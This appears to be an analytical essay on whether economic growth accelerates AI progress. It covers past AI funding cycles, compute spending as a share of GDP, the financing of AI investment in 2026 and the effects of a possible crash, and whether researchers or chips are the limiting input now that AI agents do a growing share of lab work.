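Britain's cuts are the best-known case. In the early 1970s the Science Research Council, which paid for AI research at British universities, asked the mathematician James Lighthill to assess the field. His 1973 report praised factory automation and the use of computers to study the brain but dismissed the attempt to build intelligent machines. Public funding for basic AI research in Britain soon dried up, according to *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025).

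Money was part of the council's motive. The two main AI centres, at Edinburgh and Sussex, were asking for expensive American computers, and the council doubted that the results justified the cost. In *What is science for?*, the historian Jon Agar (2020) found that the council steered the supposedly independent report from the beginning. He also attributes Lighthill's criticism to Lighthill's career-long belief that the best research solves practical problems. Haigh writes that the council wanted grounds for withdrawing money from one laboratory, Donald Michie's at Edinburgh.

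The state of the economy does not explain the timing. The British economy was growing fast when Lighthill wrote his report, and it entered recession only after the report came out. In October 1982, the computer scientist Roger Needham and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer reviewed British AI and recommended significantly upgrading Edinburgh's staff and facilities. The country was then just emerging from a deep recession, and unemployment was very high. British officials had turned against AI during a boom and reconsidered it when the economy was weak. Two decisions are too few to establish a countercyclical pattern, but they show that the state of the economy did not determine the outcome.

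Histories often call the years from 1974 to 1980 the first "AI winter", a period when money and confidence disappeared. Haigh disputes this. Membership of the main American society for AI researchers grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978, much faster than membership of its parent body, which covered all of computing. This growth suggests that the losses fell mainly on a few famous laboratories, whose members later wrote much of the history. It doesn't show that funding held up, because membership reflects interest and costs little.

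### Japan's Fifth Generation project and the 1980s

Public money for AI grew again in the 1980s because governments feared falling behind one another. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that could reason logically and handle ordinary language. The project caused alarm in the West, according to a history on the website Brewminate. The next year DARPA started the Strategic Computing Initiative, which put hundreds of millions of dollars into projects such as self-driving vehicles and assistants for pilots. Britain set up its own effort, the Alvey Programme.

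The American programme greatly increased government support for AI after the recession of 1981–82, even though Congress had recently cut civilian research to control the deficit. Japan's Fifth Generation project was probably not the only reason for the increase. War on the Rocks reports that in the summer of 1981, before that project began, a Pentagon advisory panel ranked AI second among the technologies most likely to transform defence in the 1990s.

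The decline at the end of the decade does not match the business cycle either. Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, another Communications of the ACM column, describes a bubble inflated by government money that burst in the late 1980s, after AI had failed to live up to the excitement. The American economy kept growing until it entered recession in mid-1990. DARPA's managers had also repeatedly changed the aims of Strategic Computing. After about 1990 its AI work disappeared into a larger programme for supercomputers and networks, according to *Computer technology*, a review of Strategic Computing's history in Issues in Science and Technology.

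Japan's case is harder to interpret. Its ten-year project was already due to end in 1992, soon after the country's stock and property boom collapsed, so we can't tell from the timing alone whether the slump played a part in ending it.

### Rivalry between states, and budgets in 2025 and 2026

The Fifth Generation project had a larger precedent in Sputnik. The satellite launched in October 1957, two months into an American recession, and Congress responded by greatly expanding science funding. Douglass, in *The Cold War, Technology and the American University*, credits Sputnik with making the federal government the country's main funder of research. War on the Rocks says the government was already the dominant funder, in which case Sputnik enlarged a role that the cold war had created. In either account, fear of a rival affected funding far more than the recession did, which fits Kawoomba's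 2013 example of a cold war.

Rivalry does not always lead to more public science. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an AI model that competed with leading American ones, and many commentators compared the shock to Sputnik. The Trump administration still proposed spending less on research. Its request for 2026 was $181.4 billion, 6% less than the estimate for 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*. Marginal Revolution reports proposed cuts of nearly 40% at the National Institutes of Health and 56% at the National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the basic computer science done at universities.

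These are requests, and Congress decides what the agencies receive. But the president did not make them in response to a recession, and the proposed cut to total research is nearly three times what the average relationship would imply for a five-point drop in growth. China's government, by contrast, published a plan in August 2025 to spread AI through the economy and public administration, while a long property slump was weighing on growth. The plan is not a budget, but it shows that the government made AI a priority while the economy was under strain.

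The American response may have differed from the one in 1957 partly because companies now pay for most of the country's leading AI research. A government that wants to keep ahead of a rival no longer has to fund the laboratories itself. Cuts to public science would therefore have little effect on the chips and data centres that company research depends on, but a larger effect on the supply of researchers. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that increases in civilian research budgets were followed by more doctorates in science and engineering and more working researchers. If cuts have the opposite effect, a smaller science budget in 2026 would reduce the number of trained researchers some years later.

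## How far does spending on AI depend on the wider economy?

Companies now pay for most of the chips and data centres behind leading AI systems, so a stronger economy could speed up AI by giving them more to spend. The size of this effect is easier to judge if AI spending is written as

S = s × Y

where S is yearly spending on AI, Y is GDP and s is the share of GDP that goes to AI. Economic growth raises Y. Investors' enthusiasm, competition between companies and the cost of borrowing all work through s.

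### What an extra point of growth is worth

An economy that grows by 3% a year instead of 2% is about 10% larger after ten years. If s is the same in both cases, AI spending is also 10% higher. How much time this saves depends on how fast AI's inputs are growing anyway. According to *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), leading AI companies roughly tripled their investment in compute every year for 15 years, so tripling makes a convenient illustration. Inputs that triple every year grow by 10% in

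ln(1.1) / ln(3) = 0.087 years

or about 32 days. After a decade of faster growth, the richer economy therefore reaches any given level of AI inputs about a month early. Doubling s is worth ln(2) / ln(3) = 0.63 years, or about 230 days.

Times based on current measurements are slightly longer. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity the world adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. An individual company's computing power can grow faster. OpenAI's grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

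The effect of GDP is much larger if AI spending stops rising as a share of GDP. AI spending then grows only as fast as the economy, perhaps 3% a year. AI chips have historically delivered about 30% more computing power per dollar each year, so the computing power companies buy would still grow by about 34% a year.

| Yearly growth in AI inputs | Time gained if the economy is 10% larger | Time gained if AI's share of GDP doubles |
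|---|---|---|
| Fourfold (OpenAI, 2024–25) | 25 days | 6 months |
| Threefold (illustration) | 32 days | 8 months |
| 2.5-fold (new capacity worldwide) | 38 days | 9 months |
| 1.34-fold (AI's share of GDP stays fixed) | 4 months | 2 years and 4 months |

These figures depend on the assumptions that 10% more money buys 10% more compute and that faster growth leaves s unchanged. If chip factories are already working at full capacity, some of the extra money only raises prices. Faster growth might also raise s, by making investors more optimistic, or lower it, by making other industries more attractive.

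Diminishing returns to compute don't change the result much. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes a theoretical model with the same elasticity of one half as *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, so 10% more compute makes progress about 5% faster. But compute in the model doubles every six months, so the extra 10% only brings that improvement forward by about 25 days.

### GDP as a ceiling on AI spending

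Some well-known forecasts of AI progress use GDP mainly as a limit on spending. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, did this in a 2020 forecast of when AI might have an impact comparable to the industrial revolution. She compared the compute such a system would need with the compute someone would be willing to buy. She assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that this cost would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. She based that limit partly on the cost of the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme.

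At those rates, spending would not reach the ceiling until the early 2040s. A larger economy would raise the ceiling, but it would not change Cotra's forecast for the years before then.

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) gives GDP a more direct role. It forecasts spending on the largest training run by multiplying GDP by the share of GDP spent on that run. If GDP growth rises from 3% to 7%, growth in training spending also rises by four percentage points. But Davidson expected that share to grow much faster than GDP at first, as the largest run's portion of the world's AI computing power roughly tripled each year. Once that tripling ended, spending would double about every three years until it reached roughly 1% of world GDP. In most of his simulations, AI could do all cognitive work before spending reached that level.

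The faster GDP growth in Davidson's model also comes from AI. Without automation, the model's economy grows at about 3% a year. His result supports the idea that AI can pay for its own expansion, but it does not show what a boom unrelated to AI would do.

The AI industry's yearly spending on chips and data centres is now approaching $1 trillion, or almost 1% of world output. Many people expected spending to level off sooner. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) argued that spending could not keep growing at its earlier pace, and predicted that "no one is going to spend $1T on a model by 2030." No single model has come close to costing that much.

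*GATE* (2025), a more recent economic model of AI automation, limits how quickly the chip industry can expand, so large investments in compute face sharply rising costs. AI also raises output, which leaves more to invest later. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the model supports much larger investments in AI than today's. However, the model assumes a planner who chooses the best long-run path for the whole economy. Real investors do not know whether AI will pay off, and they may invest far less than the planner would.

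The supply of chips may limit AI before GDP does. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts growth in the world's AI compute at around 2.2-fold a year, down from 3.4-fold in the past, and projects a fall to 1.25-fold by 2031. The main reason for the slowdown is a shortage of the lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Time is another constraint. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a best guess that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between starting a project and using it. On that estimate, a company that would otherwise have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030 would have it around 2035.

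The size of the economy matters again if the industry overcomes these limits. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading AI companies use most of the world's AI compute, they could keep growing fourfold a year only if total AI investment more than doubled annually. If investment doubled every year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, roughly 7% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

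### What happens if compute grows more slowly

A limit on spending delays AI only to the extent that progress depends on compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) tried to estimate the delay in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measured progress by "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that an AI system can complete with 50% reliability. The research group METR found that the time horizon of leading systems doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

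Their model has two equations. In the first,

H = F(A × C)

H is the time horizon, C is the compute used in training, and A measures the quality of the algorithms. If A doubles, the same chips do the work of twice as many. F converts this "effective compute" (A times C) into a time horizon.

The second equation describes how algorithms improve. It is the innovation model that Cunningham and colleagues use, with experimental compute in place of researchers:

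improvement in A per year ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute that researchers use for experiments, λ is again the return to more research, and β reflects how much harder improvements become as algorithms get better.

If E grows at a steady rate, A eventually does too, at λ/β times that rate. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that training and experiments take constant shares of compute. Combining the equations then gives

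growth of H = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

where ε is the percentage rise in time horizon from 1% more training compute with the same algorithms. The "1" in the brackets is the direct effect of larger training runs, and λ/β is the indirect effect through better algorithms. Both come from compute, so halving its growth rate also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

This holds only if ε stays constant as systems grow. Whitfill and colleagues tested this assumption on two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models differ in size but use nearly the same algorithms. Time horizon rose fairly steadily as training compute increased about 10,000-fold, although the gains seemed to level off near the top. The researchers describe the evidence as consistent with their theory but not decisive.

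They then applied the formula to OpenAI's spending projections, in which its compute grows at close to the past rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. The slowdown delays AI that can do month-long tasks with 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown starts. If the levelling-off in the Llama and Qwen results is real, even AI that can do week-long tasks is delayed by seven years, compared with two in the main forecast.

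The most important assumption is that compute, not research labour, limits progress in algorithms. This rules out the possibility that AI systems doing research could improve algorithms so quickly that progress accelerates without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues tested a version in which human researchers also contribute. If compute grew half as fast but OpenAI kept adding staff at its usual rate, growth in the time horizon would fall by about 45% instead of 50%. They did not test a version in which AI systems do much of the research, which is becoming more realistic. If AI labour can make up for a shortage of chips, the delays would be shorter.

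The model does not include GDP, but we can use the formula to estimate how much GDP growth matters. While compute triples each year, lowering GDP growth by one percentage point would lengthen the doubling time of the time horizon from seven months to seven months and two days. If AI's share of GDP stopped rising, the doubling time would lengthen to more than two years, and a one-point change in GDP growth would then change it by about a month.

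### Private AI funding in past downturns

Private funding for AI has fallen sharply several times, but the falls do not closely match the timing of recessions. In the 1980s, companies such as Symbolics sold Lisp machines, expensive computers designed for the programming language that most American AI researchers used. The market collapsed in 1987 because ordinary workstations could do the same work for less. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt that year, and Symbolics followed in 1993. The American economy grew by more than 3% a year from 1987 to 1989, so a recession did not start the collapse, though the recession of 1990–91 probably hurt the surviving companies.

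Research continued at companies with other sources of income. In 1989 a group at AT&T's Bell Labs trained a neural network to read handwritten digits, using methods that later became central to AI. In 1992 an IBM researcher built a program that learned by playing against itself and became nearly as good at backgammon as the best human players.

The dot-com crash hurt technology funding far more than it hurt GDP. American venture capital investment fell from about $100 billion in 2000 to about $20 billion in 2003, although the 2001 recession was mild. Few of the failed companies did AI research, which was still concentrated in universities and large corporate laboratories. During the downturn, researchers still published a face detector fast enough for ordinary cameras, in 2001, and an influential neural language model, in 2003.

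The 2008 financial crisis brought a much deeper recession, and venture capital fell by about a third in 2009. Yearly sales at Nvidia, whose graphics chips later became the main hardware for AI, dropped from $4.1 billion to $3.3 billion over two years. The company still raised its research spending from about $690 million to about $910 million, and it kept developing the software that lets programmers use its chips for general computing. In 2012, researchers in Toronto used two Nvidia chips to train AlexNet, the image-recognition system that started the modern boom in neural networks. Judging by Aghion and colleagues' work on credit constraints, a company with less cash might have dropped the software project.

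AI funding rose in 2020 despite a severe recession in which world output fell by about 3%. Central banks cut interest rates that year, and demand for digital services grew. OpenAI published its language model GPT-3 that May, and in November DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted protein structures with an accuracy that surprised biologists.

Private investment in AI fell 27% in 2022, to about $92 billion, according to Stanford University's AI Index, even though the American economy was growing. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates from near zero that year, and technology shares fell. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November. In 2023, Nvidia's AI-related sales rose more than fourfold while American interest rates climbed above 5%. High rates may have contributed to the fall in 2022, but they did not prevent the recovery once investors saw a product that people wanted.

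In most of these episodes, changes in s outweighed changes in Y. The episodes also suggest that research can survive a loss of private funding, but they are weaker evidence today because research used to cost so much less. The Toronto group needed two graphics cards, while a typical campus for training AI now costs about $8.2 billion.

### AI investment and debt in late 2026

*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), a study by an economist at Columbia Business School, puts the capital spending of five large technology companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) at about $97 billion in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh expected it to pass $800 billion in 2026. American GDP grew by about half over those six years, before adjusting for inflation. If the companies' spending had grown at the same rate, it would be about $150 billion. Most of the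 increase is for AI, though some of the spending is unrelated to it.

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that planned American data centres would require investment averaging 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032. This would be larger, relative to the economy, than the booms in canals, railways, electricity, highways or telecommunications. Zitron (2026), in *How Has AI Changed The Economy?*, objects that the figures for six of those eight years are forecasts. This is a fair objection to comparing planned data centres with railways that were actually built. But current spending is large even without the forecasts. Epoch AI estimates that worldwide AI investment in 2026 is almost 1% of world output, equal to about 3% of American GDP.

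The source of the money is also changing. Until recently, the large technology companies could pay for their data centres out of profits from advertising, software and cloud services. In 2026 their combined capital spending was on course to exceed the cash from their operations for the first time, and they now rely more on bonds, leases and joint ventures. In a typical arrangement, a separate company borrows to build a data centre, and a technology company agrees to rent it for many years. Lenders accept the risk because they trust the tenant to pay. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their compute, so they benefit indirectly from the good credit of the companies that supply it.

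These arrangements let the industry build more, but they make it harder to see who owes what. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, warned that AI financing was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in a company that uses the money to buy its chips. The Bank thought trouble in one part of the financial system had become more likely to spread to others. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), large technology companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026. That is more than twice as much as the year before and about 8% of all bonds from financially strong companies.

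Borrowing makes AI spending more sensitive to the wider economy, but growth can either help or hurt it. A recession would reduce the profits of the companies that rent data centres and make lenders more cautious. Strong growth can raise interest rates, which makes data centres that depend on borrowed money more expensive to finance. The Bank of England attributes the recent rise in British government borrowing costs mainly to higher energy prices and resilient growth, which led investors to expect higher official rates.

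### Would a crash delay AI much?

An ordinary fall in GDP would barely delay AI. The International Monetary Fund has modelled a scenario in which AI disappoints investors, technology companies slash investment and share prices tumble. World output would lose about 1.2% over two years, according to *AI拉升全球经济，脆弱临界点又在哪？* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. With the supply of new compute growing 2.5-fold a year, a 1.2% smaller economy would delay AI by about five days if s stayed the same, but in this scenario s would fall sharply.

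Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons why AI might depart from its current trend. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, a lasting slowdown in compute could delay some capabilities by years.

But a crash in spending would not immediately reduce the compute available. The world's stock of AI chips roughly tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of the year-end stock was less than a year old. Even if companies stopped increasing their spending, they would keep adding to the stock, with better chips. The table starts with a stock of 100, of which companies added 67 in the past year. It assumes that each dollar buys 30% more computing power every year and ignores chips wearing out.

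| Spending on AI chips | Stock after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No crash, stock grows 2.2-fold a year | 220 | 484 | 1,065 |
| Spending stays flat | 187 | 300 | 447 |
| Spending halves and stays there | 144 | 200 | 274 |

If spending stays flat for three years, the stock of compute ends up 13 months behind where it would have been without a crash. If spending halves, it ends up 21 months behind. Both delays are far longer than an ordinary recession would cause, but the stock still more than doubles in either case. Epoch AI likewise sees no reason to expect AI progress to hit a "wall" if spending levels off, because companies can still train new models and do research with the compute they have.

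The leading developers' compute could grow faster than the industry's as a whole. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used only 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they raised their share from 20% to 40% during three years of flat spending, their compute would still grow about ninefold. A crash might make this easier by lowering rents on data centres whose other tenants had failed, but the developers would still have to be able to pay. Anthropic's revenue rose from a rate of $9 billion a year at the start of January 2026 to $30 billion a year by the end of March, but a company that grows so fast commits to large bills in advance.

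A longer crash could do more harm. Data centres, power stations and chip factories take years to build, so if investors cancelled projects in the first year, there would be a shortage of compute several years later. About two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus is also computer equipment that may be out of date within a few years, whereas the fibre-optic cables left behind by dot-com companies were used for decades. A crash that reduced spending for a year or two would therefore probably delay AI by months. One that kept investors away for most of a decade could delay it by several years, though better algorithms would shorten either delay.

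### AI investment also raises GDP

The boom has made it hard to learn from recent data how the economy affects AI. GDP includes investment, so when a company builds a data centre, both AI spending and GDP rise. If companies in an economy with a GDP of $30 trillion raise their AI investment from $400 billion to $800 billion, the extra $400 billion equals 1.3% of GDP. If half of the extra money pays for imported chips, GDP rises by only about 0.7%, because statisticians subtract imports. In either case, growth and AI spending rise together in the data, even if growth had no effect on AI.

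Estimates of how much AI currently contributes to economic growth vary widely. PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) reports that AI could be behind about one-third of American growth. *AI Spending Powers 65% of GDP Growth*, a note from the investment firm Apollo, puts the share at about 65%, estimating that AI investment added 1.3 percentage points to growth over three quarters in which the economy grew by about 2%. Such figures depend heavily on which software and computers count as AI and on how much of the equipment is imported.

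The effect is even larger in some countries that make the equipment. South Korea's exports in July 2026 were 63% higher than a year earlier, and semiconductors and computers accounted for more than four-fifths of the increase. AMRO, a regional research body, calculated that if growth in AI investment returned to its 2024 rate, growth in East and Southeast Asia could drop to 2.5% in 2027. Apart from the pandemic, that would be the region's weakest year since the Asian financial crisis of 1997. Weaker AI investment would have caused that slowdown, although someone looking only at the GDP figures might think the slowdown had reduced AI investment.

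AI investment can also slow the rest of the economy. The Bank of England suggests that demand for capital to build data centres may be raising real interest rates worldwide, which would make borrowing more expensive for governments and other companies. AI's share of GDP would then rise partly because other investment fell.

A fairer test would use growth outside AI, or a shock to the economy that AI did not cause. The 2026 conflict in the Middle East is a partial example. It disrupted energy supplies and raised prices and interest rates around the world, yet the largest technology companies were still on course to double their capital spending. World growth held up, partly because of that spending, so the episode shows only that AI investment can withstand higher energy and borrowing costs for a while. The AI boom has not yet faced a deep recession that began outside AI.

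## Are top programmers the limiting input, and does growth produce more of them?

Top programmers are scarce, but compute appears to limit AI progress at least as much, and AI systems now do a growing share of the work. Economic growth can produce more top programmers, mainly in countries where many talented children still lack a good education, but those children need ten years or more to become researchers.

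If jimrandomh was right that top programmers are the limiting input and that growth does not readily create them, much of the extra money from growth would only raise the pay of people who already work on AI.

### Substitutes and complements

In an AI laboratory, researchers think of experiments and chips run them. If every idea needs its own experiment and the chips are always busy, one more researcher adds nothing, so researchers and chips are complements. But a laboratory with more researchers may choose its experiments more carefully or test ideas on small models first. Researchers can then make up for a shortage of chips, so the two are substitutes.

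The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. It is the percentage by which a company raises its compute per researcher when researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute. Economists call the inputs substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. A common formula for the amount of research is

research = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

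K is compute, L is the number of researchers, and the factors of ½ give them equal weight. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L. The table starts with 100 units of each, which produce 100 units of research, and then adds researchers while keeping compute fixed.

| σ | 10% more researchers | Twice as many | 10 times as many | 100 times as many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
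| 0.5 | 105 | 133 | 182 | 198 |
| 1 | 105 | 141 | 316 | 1,000 |
| 2.58 | 105 | 147 | 461 | 3,544 |
| Perfect substitutes | 105 | 150 | 550 | 5,050 |

For small changes in the number of researchers, the elasticity hardly matters unless it is close to zero. If an extra point of economic growth over a decade produced 10% more researchers, the laboratory would do about 5% more research in almost every row of the table. The elasticity matters much more if AI systems can do researchers' work, because a company could then run thousands of copies. With an elasticity of 0.5, research could never quite double, however many copies the company ran.

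### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They used the equation

ln(K/L) = constant + σ × ln(w/r)

where w is researchers' pay and r is the price of compute. If companies double their compute per employee whenever compute halves in price relative to pay, σ is 1. Over the decade, compute became far cheaper relative to pay and the companies bought so much more of it that the estimate came out at 2.58, which makes people and compute strong substitutes.

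Whitfill and Wu then measured compute by the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its leading model, and got −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so people and experiments look like almost perfect complements.

The results disagree because leading models grew faster than compute got cheaper. If the price of a calculation falls to a tenth while the leading model comes to need 1,000 times as many calculations, a full-sized experiment costs 100 times as much. Suppose a company's compute bill grows faster than its wage bill. Judged by the price of a calculation, the company has switched to an input that was getting cheaper, whereas judged by the price of a full-sized experiment, it has kept spending more on an input whose price was rising, because its researchers could not do without it.

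Neither estimate is reliable. If raw compute were the right measure, adding the size of the leading model to the equation should not have changed σ, but it changed σ completely. The estimate based on large experiments rests on very poor data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, which amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. The estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite implies that OpenAI used about nine times as much compute for research as for training in 2024. An error in the ratio would do no harm if it were the same every year, but it could distort both results if the ratio drifted over the decade.

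The data consist of only 27 observations and count all employees alike, including those in sales. They can show how AI companies trade off staff against chips in general, but they can't test jimrandomh's claim about a small group of top programmers.

OpenAI's researchers seem to value compute somewhat more than colleagues. OpenAI surveyed 101 people about what they would give up to keep their coding agents, AI systems that write and run code with little supervision. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its headcount, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Whitfill and colleagues assumed that σ is 1 when they added human researchers to their model of compute slowdowns. Under that assumption, and if both losses would hurt equally, compute has a weight of about 0.59 and people 0.41, so 10% more researchers would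 produce about 4% more research. The question was hypothetical, though, and people may have imagined losing their least useful colleagues.

An episode at OpenAI in August 2026 also suggests that chips are scarcer than ideas. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how new security rules restricted work on Astra, the company's most advanced model. In the following week, the compute that researchers used for trial-and-error training on Astra-class models fell by 59%. They shifted about 85% of that compute to other models. They therefore had other experiments waiting for chips, although these may have been less valuable than the ones they replaced.

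### What researchers' pay shows

The pay offers of 2025 suggest that some researchers are scarce. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The New York Times reported that Meta then agreed to pay Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $250 million over four years. High pay extended beyond a few stars, with OpenAI's stock awards averaging about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to The Wall Street Journal.

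These sums are small compared with the cost of compute. Deitke's package comes to about $62 million a year, less than 0.1% of the roughly $70 billion that Meta spent on data centres and other capital investments in 2025. A researcher who made that equipment 1% more productive would be worth about $700 million. Top researchers can therefore become much more expensive just because companies own more chips, even if the researchers are no rarer.

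A high salary also reflects competition between companies. When Meta hires a researcher from OpenAI, Meta gains partly because OpenAI loses. The researcher may bring knowledge of methods that OpenAI keeps secret, which helps Meta catch up but adds much less to AI as a whole. A company may pay $250 million for that advantage even if the researcher makes little difference to when advanced AI arrives.

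Other teams can sometimes reproduce a breakthrough quickly. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and DeepSeek published a comparable one in January 2025. It helped DeepSeek greatly to know that the approach worked, so OpenAI's researchers may still have made the technique arrive sooner. But once they had shown it was possible, progress did not depend on them alone.

### Better methods still need compute

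Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in models' capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25. Three years later, Anthropic was building far more capable models with less than five times as much training compute.

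Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. People and chips can both be important because researchers find better methods by running many experiments. A company with few chips can test few ideas, even if the model it finally trains is fairly small.

Kaplan's account makes it less likely that algorithmic progress is still mainly a by-product of larger training runs, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggested it was in earlier years. It does not show how much of the progress came from a few exceptional researchers, from thousands of competent ones, or from the AI systems they now work with.

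### How much of the work AI now does

AI writes most of the code at some leading companies. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024.

Research has almost certainly not sped up 45-fold. Suppose an engineer spent half of each day in 2024 writing code and the other half planning, reading results and talking to colleagues. If the job needs code and the other work in fixed proportions, a machine that writes code instantly can at most double the amount of each that the engineer gets done. A 45-fold rise in code therefore means engineers now produce far more code for each decision they make, and much of it is probably worth less than the code they used to write by hand.

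Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates how much of the company's research and development AI performs. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision. The measure weights tasks by how long they would take a person, and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. If Claude did a quarter of the work with no human time, and the rest went no faster, research would speed up by about a third. The time people spend supervising Claude reduces that gain, but Claude also helps with tasks that people lead.

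In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. The assessment had no comparison group without AI, and it leaves out most of the evidence that METR found most informative because Anthropic considered it confidential. Progress on clearly defined tasks may also exaggerate progress on harder research.

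OpenAI's survey suggests a smaller gain. With the weights estimated above, a team that lost 40% of its people would do about 19% less research. If losing its agents would have the same effect, the agents currently raise the team's output by about 23%. This rough calculation relies on a hypothetical question, but it is a useful check on claims that AI has already made human researchers unimportant.

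In November 2026 OpenAI published a second report, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, which compares agents' performance on different kinds of work. Between March and October, agents went from completing 23% to 46% of tasks without help when the tasks would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% when they would take four to eight. Better agents could explain the increase, but researchers may also have learned which tasks to hand over. Success also depended heavily on the type of task. EconoTimes reports a rate of 79% for watching training runs for problems but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

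OpenAI already uses AI labour on a scale comparable to human labour. At list prices, its median researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day in October. That is about $600,000 over a working year, as much as many well-paid engineers earn. The real cost to OpenAI is lower, since it does not pay its own list prices. But agents also use chips that could run experiments, so replacing people with AI makes compute scarcer.

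### Tasks that still need people

People still decide what to work on, judge which ideas and results deserve more effort, and choose whether to scale up or release a system. In its September report, OpenAI found that high-level planning made up very little of its agents' output. It also found that people had stepped in at least once on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully over the previous six months. In November the company still described humans as "central to AI development", according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

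In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion after testing six recent models on tasks from its own work. On every task, all six fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of the employee standard and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which would make it risky to let them choose a laboratory's next project. Epoch AI studies AI rather than building it, so its tasks differ from those at a leading AI company.

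This gap may close soon. OpenAI's staff credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, at least in the cases the company examined, but said its coding agent, Codex, helped generate key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an advantage in ideas, according to The Rundown AI. AI systems already produce new results in mathematics, where checking a formal proof takes little computing power. Checking an idea about AI often takes a large experiment, so good judgement about which ideas to test saves more money than it does in mathematics.

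*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which AI can improve in two ways. It can become more efficient, so that each chip does more of the research AI can already do, or more capable, so that fewer tasks require a person. Research tasks in the model are complements, so greater efficiency eventually stops helping if people still have to do some of them. The people who can do those tasks well then become more valuable.

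Top programmers probably still limit AI progress, but the scarce skill has shifted since 2013 from writing difficult code to choosing good research directions. If AI learns to choose well too, the supply of talented people will matter little, and the result will depend on how much progress depends on chips. Whitfill and Wu find that AI systems doing research could then improve algorithms ever faster without extra compute if σ is above 1 and ideas do not become harder to find too quickly. If σ is below 1, this would happen only if each proportional improvement made the next one easier, which they consider unlikely.

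### Can exceptional programmers be trained?

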